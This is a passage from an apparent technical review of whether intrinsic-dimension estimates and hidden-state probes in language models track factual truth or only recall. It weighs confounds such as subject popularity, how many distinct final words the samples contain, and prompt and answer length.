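Models make fewer errors about famous people, but a larger share of those errors are associated errors. They make up about 1% of errors in the lowest popularity bin and 29% in the highest. Someone who mostly asks about well-known subjects will therefore see many more associated errors than the overall counts suggest.

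The norms of the hidden states at the name fit this pattern. In Llama, the average norm for associated errors was close to that for correct answers at every layer, while the norm for unassociated errors was smaller, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to popularity, since names that occur often in training tend to produce larger norms. Differences in norm can distort an ID comparison.

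In the early layers, the last-token hidden states within each group have an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, this falls to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. A hidden state with little information about the person mostly reflects the wording shared by all prompts of the same type.

### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. For most of the detectors they used 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors for training, and 200 of each for testing. These are the AUROCs on Llama:

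| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. A score of 0.69 is weak but clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth even when the error is associated. The paper's title accurately describes them as "mainly" reflecting recall.

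The subject's popularity alone reaches 0.87 on unassociated errors, without access to the model, and the best probe adds only 0.06. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be the subject's fame. Any ID difference between groups that are not matched for popularity could also reflect fame.

Refusal training shows the same limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was no more likely to refuse a question that had led to an associated error than one it had answered correctly. When they trained a second copy to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

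### What the results predict for intrinsic dimension

If ID reflects recall, correct answers and associated errors should have about the same ID at a given layer, and unassociated errors should have a different one. If it reflects truth, both kinds of error should differ in ID from correct answers. Each model produced more than 1,200 answers of each kind, which is enough to test this.

A recall signal would also become less accurate for better-known subjects, because more of the errors about them are associated. For any fixed score, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by their shares. A signal with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.50 on associated ones would have an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama's overall mixture, in which 16% of errors are associated, and 0.78 in the most popular bin, where 29% are.

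The existing LID results fit this only in part. If LID tracked recall, it should score close to chance on TruthfulQA, and it does. But it should do better on TriviaQA, where many wrong answers are presumably guesses, and Wang and colleagues found equally low scores there.

It is harder to predict which group should have the higher ID. Recalled answers might have it, because each person adds specific information to the hidden state. Yin and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 2, but they measured ID at the end of the answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the prompt.

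The cosine similarities measure how tightly each group of hidden states is clustered, but they don't determine its ID, because a tight cluster can have the same ID as a loose one. If we rescale every hidden state to length 1, the variance of a large group around its mean is 1 minus its average cosine similarity. This variance is about 0.8 for correct answers and 0.5 for unassociated errors, so the guesses are more tightly clustered.

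### Equal dimension, different position

Two groups of hidden states can have the same ID and still be easy to separate. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE use only distances between points. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in a group moves the group but leaves the distances within it unchanged, so its ID stays the same. A probe can use the difference in position to separate the two groups.

Suppose recalled and guessed answers form two ten-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same spread in every dimension. If their centres are two standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between the centres has an AUROC of 0.92, even though the two clouds have the same ID.

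LID also fails to separate the two groups in this example, even though it is computed on both together. Suppose the clouds have the same number of points. Reflecting every point through the midpoint between the centres swaps the two clouds and preserves all distances. The LIDs therefore follow the same distribution in both groups, so their AUROC is 0.5 however far apart the centres are.

The TruthfulQA results of Cho and colleagues come close to this arrangement. Two group averages classified answers well, but local intrinsic dimension (LID) barely beat chance. The two groups also had similar local densities.

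To find how many directions carry the difference, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, a method that looks for directions along which the hidden states vary together with the labels. They kept a given number of these directions and trained a probe on them alone. In all 11 models the AUROC was highest with between 2 and 8 directions. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Directions kept | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
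|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

The score falls after the peak because the extra directions contain mostly variation unrelated to correctness, and a probe with limited training data can overfit to it. The location of the peak is approximate. In a second test on the same questions, Qwen2-7B did best with 12 directions, though 8 were almost as good.

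These 2 to 8 dimensions are the directions that help to tell the groups apart, whereas ID is the number of directions in which the hidden states vary. In the example of the two clouds, one direction separates the clouds, but the ID is 10. Cho and colleagues estimated the ID separately, using the MLE on correct and incorrect answers pooled together, and found about 8 to 12 at the layers where probes worked best.

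Across layers and models, a lower ID tended to go with a higher AUROC, but the correlation was only −0.43, which accounts for 18% of the variance. In GPT-2, the ID fell from 24.3 at the first layer to 8.9 at the last, while the AUROC rose from 0.632 to 0.772. Both quantities change with depth, so they would correlate somewhat even if neither affected the other.

### Ready-made answers and the model's own

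Probes on TruthfulQA score 0.80 to 0.97 in the 11 models, which appears to conflict with the results of Cheang and colleagues. TruthfulQA's false answers are misconceptions that a model has probably read many times. If they resemble associated errors, we would expect scores of about 0.6 or 0.7 based on those results.

The most likely explanation is that Cho and colleagues used ready-made answers instead of the models' own. Many of the false answers may be ones that the model would never give, and it may be easy to tell that they do not fit. By contrast, a model's own error is an answer that it selected over the correct one.

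Cho and colleagues measured this difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For Qwen2-7B, the two averages reached an AUROC of 0.957 on ready-made answers but only 0.688 on answers the model chose itself.

Wording could also help separate true from false answers on TruthfulQA. Length doesn't explain the result, since it gave an AUROC of only 0.54 on its own. Cho and colleagues tested reworded answers to rule out style and still obtained 0.926. But the rewording only added an opening such as "To be precise", so any differences in style within the answers themselves would have remained.

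The probes did not learn a general sign of truth either. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, which shows that the datasets share something that probes trained on only one of them miss.

There is some evidence that models use the direction these probes find. Cho and colleagues added it to, or subtracted it from, the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while the model wrote its own answers to 617 new questions. The error rate was 61% when they subtracted the direction and 52% when they added it, while a random direction made less than one point of difference. They judged the answers by overlapping keywords, a crude method, but its crudeness does not easily explain why only the learned direction had an effect. So hidden states do contain some information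 about correctness, at least for misconceptions, but the signal is much weaker in a model's own answers than the scores on ready-made answers suggest.

### Two routes to a probe's verdict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used a similar intervention to study where a probe's information comes from. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using 2,000 training and 2,000 test questions from each dataset. They trained a probe to detect false answers, then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

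Luo and colleagues also deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's output shifted substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Replacing the question's subject with one from a different question changed the probe's classification more often in question-anchored cases.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question matters when the model has the relevant knowledge, but that the probe otherwise relies on patterns in the answer. This agrees with the finding that recalled answers depend on information flowing from the name.

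However, their definition alone could produce the difference in accuracy. Suppose the probe labels nearly every answer false when it has no access to the question. The labels that change would then be the ones that began as "true", and if the probe is reasonably accurate, most of those answers are correct. Comparing the two kinds of case only among answers that the probe first labeled true would remove this problem.

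The same concern applies to a second result, that other probes could predict from the hidden states which kind a case was, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on the three models in the main results. This is unsurprising if the kind of case largely matches the first probe's output. Luo and colleagues also combined separate probes for the two kinds, which is more useful in practice because it improved detection. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions.

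A hidden state at the end of an answer contains information about the answer itself, which a hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot. Intrinsic dimension measured at the end of an answer, as in the LID studies, could therefore differ between groups of answers because they contain different kinds of words, even if the model's attempt at recall left no trace in the hidden states.

The study also labels answers only as true or false, without dividing the errors as Cheang and colleagues do. If their account is right, associated errors should be mostly question-anchored, and a probe should often classify them as true. Applying both masking tests to the same answers would check this.

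### What the question and the output already show

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own hidden states as it read the question, and others used the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. On standard evaluations, they found that using the model's own hidden states gave no advantage. They suspect this is because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If so, a classifier may be detecting how hard or obscure a question is, which any model can represent, rather than whether this model has stored the answer.

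*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe of the model's hidden state with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as its category. Using the hidden state made predictions of whether an answer was correct 2.4 percentage points more accurate over all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure subjects, but both differences are within the noise. The paper points out that a model must represent its decision to refuse or answer, because it carries out that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is true.

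Hidden states do better in other comparisons, but the results depend on the baseline. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. From 50 labelled questions, they computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then chose whichever option lay farthest in that direction. This was more accurate than choosing by the models' own probabilities, by 10 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

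The baseline in these comparisons is weak. It scores the text of each option by its average log-probability, without showing the model the options together or letting it choose a letter. Asking the model directly can work much better. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. On three ordinary question sets, this gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as using the two averages in its hidden states. The averages did much better only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their AUROC there was 0.93, compared with 0.48 for the probability of "Yes".

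Even that advantage may not extend to answers that a model writes itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of several TriviaQA questions, then used the direction learned from ARC-Challenge to pick one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to the difference in format between short options and full sentences. The change of task may also have contributed, because directions learned from different question sets were often close to perpendicular.

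*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures most directly how much hidden states add to signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where the model had to name identifiers that exist in a fixed database, it raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, since knowing which identifier the Qwen model had named was enough for an AUROC of 0.98.

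## Word frequency and the number of distinct final words

Osman and colleagues found that whether nouns or prepositions have the higher intrinsic dimension (ID) in Qwen3-8B depends on how many different words the samples contain. They first compared 10,000 hidden states of nouns with 10,000 of prepositions, using GRIDE at a neighbourhood scale of 128. The nouns had the higher ID at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43, because English has few prepositions. When the researchers took 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, the prepositions had the higher ID.

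Recalled and guessed answers can also differ in how many distinct words they end in. This difference may give the two groups different IDs even if recall has no effect on the hidden states.

### Eleven datasets with different numbers of nouns

To study variety by itself, Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets from Wikipedia articles. Each sample is three complete sentences followed by part of a fourth, which stops at a chosen noun.

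Each dataset has 10,000 samples and either 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 distinct nouns. All the nouns in a dataset occur equally often, so the dataset with 25 nouns has 400 samples of each. The preceding text is drawn independently for each sample, so even the dataset with a single noun covers a wide range of contexts.

Osman and colleagues estimated the ID at neighbourhood scales of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they repeated the analysis on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek LLM 7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They also drew the samples for each dataset four times, and the results were almost the same each time.

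At every scale, the ID curves formed two groups. Datasets with few nouns had a low ID throughout the network, and datasets with many nouns had a high one. Adding nouns lowered the ID within the low group but raised it within the high group until it leveled off.

### Where neighbours start to include other words

The explanation starts from the fact that a word's hidden states in different contexts tend to lie closer to each other than to those of other words. Each word therefore forms a cluster. Let N be the number of samples, n the number of distinct final words, and m = N/n the number of samples per word. A sample then has m − 1 possible neighbours that end in the same word. GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbours, the k-th and the one half as far down the list, which leaves three possibilities:

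- If k is less than m, both neighbours can end in the same word as the sample. The estimate describes how the hidden states of one word vary with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the farther neighbour must end in another word, while the nearer one can still end in the same word.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must end in other words. The estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to each other, which is the global regime.

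The change begins when k = m. Since m is N/n, this happens at

n = N/k

and the global regime begins at twice that number. With N = 10,000 and k = 128, other words must start to enter at about 78 distinct words, and both neighbours must be other words from about 156.

For each scale, exactly one of the eleven datasets falls between the two limits:

| Scale k | Change begins (N/k) | Global regime begins (2N/k) | Dataset in between |
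|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 nouns | 1,250 nouns | 1,000 nouns |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 |

This matches the results, in which a single curve lay between the two groups at every scale. The rule also implies that the change depends only on the ratio k/m. When Osman and colleagues plotted ID against this ratio, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided, though less closely at the last layer. The formula has no adjustable constants, so the researchers could not have fitted it to the data.

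It is less clear why adding nouns lowers the ID in the local regime. Osman and colleagues suggest that a larger cluster covers more of the directions in which context can change a word. The edge of the cluster may also contribute. When a word has few samples, the k-th neighbour lies far out in its cluster, where the density of points falls, and this lowers the estimate.

The formula explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. In the first comparison, each noun had about four samples on average, so at k = 128 the noun estimate was in the global regime. Each preposition had about 233 on average, so the preposition estimate was mostly in the local regime. Rare prepositions would have had fewer, but most samples belong to common ones. The first comparison therefore compared the arrangement of many nouns with the variation within single prepositions.

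With 400 samples per word, both estimates are in the local regime. The second result therefore means that a preposition's hidden states vary in more directions across contexts than a noun's do. This makes sense, since the role of a word like "of" depends heavily on the words around it. We can't tell from this result which class has the higher ID in the global regime. One could find out by using the same 25 words from each class with only 40 samples per word, because the 64th and 128th neighbours would then have to be samples of other words.

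### Replications and the two peaks

The same transition appeared in all eight models. It also appeared when Osman and colleagues replaced GRIDE with the MLE, and when they used a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns. All the text came from English Wikipedia, so the formula still needs testing on other kinds of writing, including short answers to questions.

They also checked directly that words form clusters. For each sample, they computed the share of its m − 1 nearest neighbours that ended in the same word. This share stayed close to 1 in the early and middle layers but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers of the most varied datasets. If words did not cluster at all, it would be about 1/n, or 0.0004 for 2,500 nouns. The clusters therefore loosen with depth but do not disappear. Other words have to enter the neighbourhood at N/k, but in late layers they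 may enter sooner.

The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and was fairly stable across scales, so the mix of final words is unlikely to cause the usual rise and fall of ID.

A sharp second peak in the last layers appeared only at the transition, for example with 100 nouns at k = 128. That curve starts among the low curves and joins the high ones by the end of the network. As the clusters loosen, the estimate shifts from describing single words to the whole vocabulary, and the ID appears to jump. Osman and colleagues conclude that this second peak is an artefact.

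Other late peaks may have a different cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the late peak in their profiles to surface details. They used TwoNN, for which k is 2, on 10,000 answers, so by the formula the transition starts at 5,000 distinct final tokens. But real answers repeat some final tokens more than others. Some tokens may end hundreds of answers and others only one, so the two regimes would be mixed at every layer. Plotting the share of same-word neighbours against depth would show whether that share falls where the late peak rises.

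### The 2024 LID result

Yin and colleagues computed LID scores with N = 2,000 answers and k = 500 neighbours, for which the formula gives n = 4. Answers to trivia questions have far more than four distinct final words among them, so almost every neighbourhood must contain many answers that end in a different word.

All 2,000 answers share one collection of neighbours, so a difference in LID cannot come from one group having a more varied collection. It could come from how common each answer's final word is. For example, suppose that 100 of an answer's neighbours end in the same word and lie half as far away as the farthest neighbour. For the other 399, let the logarithm of the farthest distance divided by their own average 0.08. The MLE gives

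499 / (100 × 0.693 + 399 × 0.08) ≈ 4.9

An answer with a unique final word has no such close neighbours. If the average over all its neighbours is 0.08, its LID is 1/0.08, or 12.5. False answers would therefore tend to have a higher LID if their final words were rarer in the collection, even if the hidden states contained no signal of truth.

The same problem could affect the comparison of 1,000 true answers with 1,000 false ones. With TwoNN, the transition starts at 500 distinct final words. If the true answers had 300 distinct final words and the false ones had 800, most true answers could have neighbours with the same final word, but many false answers could not. The false group would then probably have the higher ID, as it did on TriviaQA.

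This explanation is an inference from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it. Yin and colleagues do not report how varied the final words were, and those of false answers could be either more or less varied than those of true ones. A model that does not know an answer might fall back on a few common names, which would make the final words of false answers less varied. The last token of an answer may also be a full stop, as it is in one of the five false answers they publish in full and in none of the five reference answers. On the other hand, their labels can count a wordy correct answer as false, and longer answers may end in a wider range of words.

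In the published examples, LID can change considerably from one token to the next. It was 7.54, 8.61, 13.34 and 5.05 over the four tokens of the false answer "John Cusack". The gap between the highest and lowest values is larger than any difference between the final LIDs of the true and false answers in those examples.

It would help to count the distinct final tokens in the true and false groups of the original data. Each answer could also be scored by how many others share its final token. If the AUROC of that score were close to the 0.771 that LID reached on TriviaQA, the hidden states would have added little beyond this count.

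### Three kinds of frequency

"Word frequency" can refer to how often an answer's final word appears in the experiment, how often that word appears in the model's training text, or how often the subject's name appears in that text. For example, if a model guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, "Portland" may end a dozen answers in the experiment. It also occurs very often in the training text, but "Brenda Johnston" may hardly occur there.

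The experiments of Osman and colleagues are direct evidence that the frequency of the final word in the sample affects ID. Earlier, *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) found that the number of distinct words in a grammatical class was related to how the class's dimension changed between a network's input and output, although it used a different measure of dimension.

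Comparisons that do not control for the number of distinct final words are hard to interpret. In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) report that nouns, verbs and other open-class words occupy higher-dimensional regions than short function words in BERT and GPT-2. Function words come from a small set, so this difference could have the same cause as the one in the unmatched comparison of nouns and prepositions.

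Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, estimated ID within single documents, drawing each token's neighbours from all the words in the document. They found that the ID of function words rises and falls earlier than that of content words. A classifier given only a token's LID at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.81. Vallisa and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the hidden states reflects a word's grammatical role. But "the" may occur dozens of times in a document where most nouns occur once or twice, so repetition could explain part of the result.

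**Frequency of a token in the training text.** Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. They took 2,000 short excerpts and estimated the LID of each from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in a separate set of 15,000. They then tried to predict LID from 46 features of the text, three of which described how common the excerpt's tokens are in the Pile. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, all 46 features explained 50.5% of the variance in LID, and the features other than frequency explained 50.4%. Across nine combinations of model and layer, leaving out the frequency features lowered the explained variance by at most 0.4 percentage points.

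Token frequency therefore adds almost nothing to the other features. It could still be related to LID, because features such as average word length and the share of common nouns may contain much of the same information. Predicting LID from frequency alone would show how strong the relationship is. All the excerpts end at a sentence boundary, so the final token is normally a full stop. This controls well for variety in the final word, but the experiment cannot show whether a rare final word has a different LID from a common one.

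Studies of individual words suggest that word frequency might affect the estimated dimension. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) took ten hidden states for each of 39,621 words in BERT and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contained them. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training text. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) had found a correlation of 0.63 on a sample of 500 words. The clusters of common words may therefore overlap more with others, which would change the neighbours that an estimator uses, although a larger radius does not by itself mean a higher dimension.

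The matched comparison of nouns and prepositions used 400 samples of each word, but common prepositions occur far more often in training text than most nouns. This difference in frequency could partly explain the prepositions' higher ID.

Poorly trained tokens can distort estimates even before the first layer. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) estimated the ID of the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. The estimate rises from 27 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 122 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Quemy traced the rise to a group of unusually short vectors. Most other tokens have these vectors as their nearest neighbours, at nearly equal distances, which pushes the ratios towards 1. Without the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every model size.

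Some of the short vectors belong to tokens that the model never learned to use, but in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shortest vectors tended to belong to common tokens. The measurements cover only the input table, so they don't show how far the distortion reaches into the later layers.

**Frequency of the subject in the training text.** None of these studies measures how the ID of hidden states changes with the frequency of a question's subject. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives indirect evidence that the geometry changes. It finds that a factual relation is more likely to take a linear form in the hidden states when its terms occur often in training. Roughly, this means that one linear formula can turn a subject's hidden state into the answer's. But a linear map can exist between sets of any dimension, so the finding doesn't predict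 whether well-known subjects have a higher or lower ID.

Surprise may also link word frequency to LID. Domenichelli and Macocco's team found that excerpts that were harder for the model to predict tended to have higher LID. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was 0.37 for Pythia and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.16 for Apertus-8B. An obscure name is usually harder to predict than a famous one, so it could raise a prompt's LID even without any attempt to recall facts about the person.

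### Matching the words in a test of recall

The easiest way to control the final word is to take the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Birthplace prompts built from one template all end in the same word, so both groups are in the local regime at any scale smaller than the group.

That may not be enough in the late layers, where the hidden state increasingly reflects the word the model is about to produce. When it guesses, the model might keep naming the same few large cities, while the birthplaces it recalls are more varied. The two groups should therefore also have the same mix of answers.

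For measurements at the end of the answer, the recalled and guessed groups should have the same final words in the same proportions. An experimenter could choose 40 cities and, for each one, collect 25 people whose birthplace the model recalls as that city and 25 others for whom it guesses that city. Each group would then have 1,000 answers, and the final tokens would be equally common in the training text. With 25 answers per city, GRIDE is in the local regime at k = 16 and the global regime at k = 64. Both scales are worth reporting because recall might affect only one of them, but k = 32 would mix the two.

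The share of same-word neighbours should also be similar in the two groups at each layer. To see how large a difference in ID chance alone can produce, the experimenter could repeatedly shuffle the labels "recalled" and "guessed" among answers that name the same city, recomputing the IDs each time.

Subject frequency is the hardest to match, and common substitutes for it are unreliable. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often people, places and other entities appear in Wikidata and how often they appear in Dolma, a collection of training text. It is better to count each name in the training text itself, which is possible for models such as Pythia. Each person whose birthplace the model recalls should then be paired with someone whose name is equally common but whose birthplace it guesses.

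Cheang and colleagues found that models are rarely right about obscure people, so such pairs would be scarce for those people. Most pairs would have to come from better-known subjects, and the test would then provide little evidence about the subjects on which models guess most often.

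## Prompt length, answer length and sample size

Recalled and guessed answers can also differ in length, and length alone can change an ID estimate. A longer text supplies more points for a within-text estimate, and a longer prompt gives the last token more context in an across-prompt estimate. False answers tend to be longer than true ones, and a common labelling method exaggerates this difference.

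### The number of points

For N points on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Capelli shows that curvature and uneven density add an error to the TwoNN estimate that is proportional to the square of this distance, or N^(−2/d). Halving that error takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, which is twice as many in two dimensions, 32 times in ten and 4,096 times in 24. This is why the estimate for Capelli's 24-dimensional molecule was still far too low with 200,000 configurations.

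A text of a few hundred tokens is a small sample by this standard. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) drew 500 points from surfaces of known dimension and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation for three of these surfaces.

| True dimension | TwoNN | MLE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 ± 0.28 | 4.78 ± 0.04 |
| 10 | 9.17 ± 0.53 | 8.25 ± 0.07 |
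| 20 | 15.90 ± 0.90 | 13.54 ± 0.10 |

The MLE varied much less between samples but was further from the true value, so close agreement between repeated estimates doesn't show that they are right. Binnie and colleagues also found that on surfaces with fewer than six dimensions, TwoNN and GRIDE were often accurate with 625 or 1,250 points, while the MLE needed 2,500 to 5,000. With few points, each point's nearest neighbours are farther away, so a neighbourhood takes in more of the surface's curvature and can even include points from a different part of the surface. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives this as the reason for a skewed estimate on a helix with 2,500 points, where a point's eighth neighbour could lie on another part of the curve.

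Noise can push estimates up even when the sample is small. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) placed 500 points on spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space and added noise with a scale of 0.05. TwoNN gave estimates about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. The paper attributes the errors to the small sample, the curvature and the high ambient dimension, but noise could explain the result for the circle. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are on average only about 0.013 apart, so the noise largely determines which points are neighbours. Adding points would have made this worse. The average error exceeded the 50% limit that the paper had set in advance, so it drew no conclusions from its ID measurements on real networks.

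The estimators also assume that the points are independent draws, which the tokens of a text are not. *IdEst* (2026) gives an extreme example, with up to 200 points at equal intervals along a one-dimensional helix. Neither the MLE nor TwoNN found the right dimension, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as the sample grew. This happened because a point's two nearest neighbours, one on each side, are equally far away. The ratio of their distances is therefore 1, and the estimate divides by the logarithm of that ratio, which is 0. But Capelli found no systematic effect on the estimate when varying the time between successive configurations of the molecule, which changes how strongly they depend on each other.

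Sample size matters across prompts too, because models rarely produce equal numbers of recalled and guessed answers. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Suppose both groups have a true ID of 10, and the estimate for the smaller group is 8.0. By Capelli's formula, the estimate for the larger group would be about 8.6. An experimenter might mistake that gap of 0.6 for a sign of guessing. Estimating the larger group's ID from random subsets of 1,406 answers would remove the gap. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ID of 1,000 true answers with that of 1,000 false ones.

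### Token clouds of equal length

The easiest way to control length in a within-text estimate is to cut every text to the same number of tokens. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues kept the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile and applied GRIDE to the token vectors at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They consider about 500 tokens the minimum for a reliable estimate, far more than a short factual answer contains.

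They then compared each text's ID with its average surprisal, which is also the model's prediction loss on that text:

average surprisal = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The positive correlation between the two was strong in all four models, began in the early layers, and also appeared with two other estimators. Every text had the same length, so length cannot explain the correlation.

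Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the model's output. The last hidden state determines a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities. If the scores vary in more directions, the model should on average spread its probability over more words. They support this with a simplified case in which every way of dividing the probability among D words is equally likely. The average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is then

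1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

This is 1.93 for 10 words and 2.60 for 20, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of D.

Real predictions may not behave this way. A model that hasn't learned the names in a list may have high surprisal at each name but make nearly the same prediction every time, which would lower the dimension.

Other evidence is less favourable to a link between ID and surprisal. Du and Tanaka-Ishii list the correlation dimension and perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) of 60 encyclopedia articles in Qwen2.5-32B, also of equal length, at 20,000 tokens each. The correlation between the two measures is −0.01. The studies may differ because they measure dimension from different vectors, but the choice of texts may matter as much. The Pile mixes 22 sources, while the encyclopedia articles are all academic philosophy, so the link found in the Pile may partly reflect differences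 between kinds of text.

### More context for the last token

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also tested the effect of context length while keeping the number of points fixed. They measured the same articles repeatedly, varying how many preceding tokens the model could use for each prediction. In Pythia-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average correlation dimension rose from about 3 with very little context to about 8 with 32 tokens, then fell gradually to about 6.5 with longer contexts.

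With one token of context, a model makes the same prediction after every "the", so many of the points nearly coincide and the dimension is low. With a little more context, these predictions differ. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that with still more context, the model discards the redundant differences.

Many factual questions are shorter than 32 tokens, the range where dimension rose most steeply. If hidden states behave like these predictions, a few extra tokens in one group of prompts could raise that group's estimated dimension. Models guess more often when asked about obscure people, and those prompts would tend to be longer because tokenizers usually split rare names into more pieces than common ones.

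The direct evidence on whether text length affects across-prompt ID is mixed. Baroni and colleagues found the highest IDs for their longest texts, but those texts also differed from the others in content. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results with 20 and 128 tokens in the two models they checked.

Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, lengthened prompts by adding worked examples. They gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B the same 5,000 questions with 0 to 20 examples before each, and applied TwoNN to the last token's hidden states. They did this for MMLU, CommonsenseQA and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

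The ID averaged over the layers tended to rise at first and fluctuated until the prompt had about 5 to 10 examples. With more examples it levelled off or fell. Janapati and Ji suspected that it levelled off because different prompts reused the same examples, which would make the prompts artificially similar. But it also levelled off when no two prompts shared an example.

In five of the six combinations of model and question set, accuracy was at or near its highest when ID peaked. Janapati and Ji propose using the ID peak to decide how many examples to include. But adding examples simultaneously makes the prompt longer, shows the model what kind of answer to give, and adds random material that differs between prompts, which could itself raise the ID. Putting the same five examples in front of every question would lengthen the prompts without adding that variation.

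Higher accuracy did not consistently go with higher ID either. In Janapati and Ji's experiments, models trained on a task were more accurate than models that were only given examples in the prompt, but they generally had a lower ID. The estimates also depended on the estimator. Across all these experiments, TwoNN and the MLE with 50 neighbours had a correlation of 0.7, so about half of the variance in one estimate is unrelated to the other. Janapati and Ji nevertheless treat this correlation as reassuring.

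### Answer length as a detector

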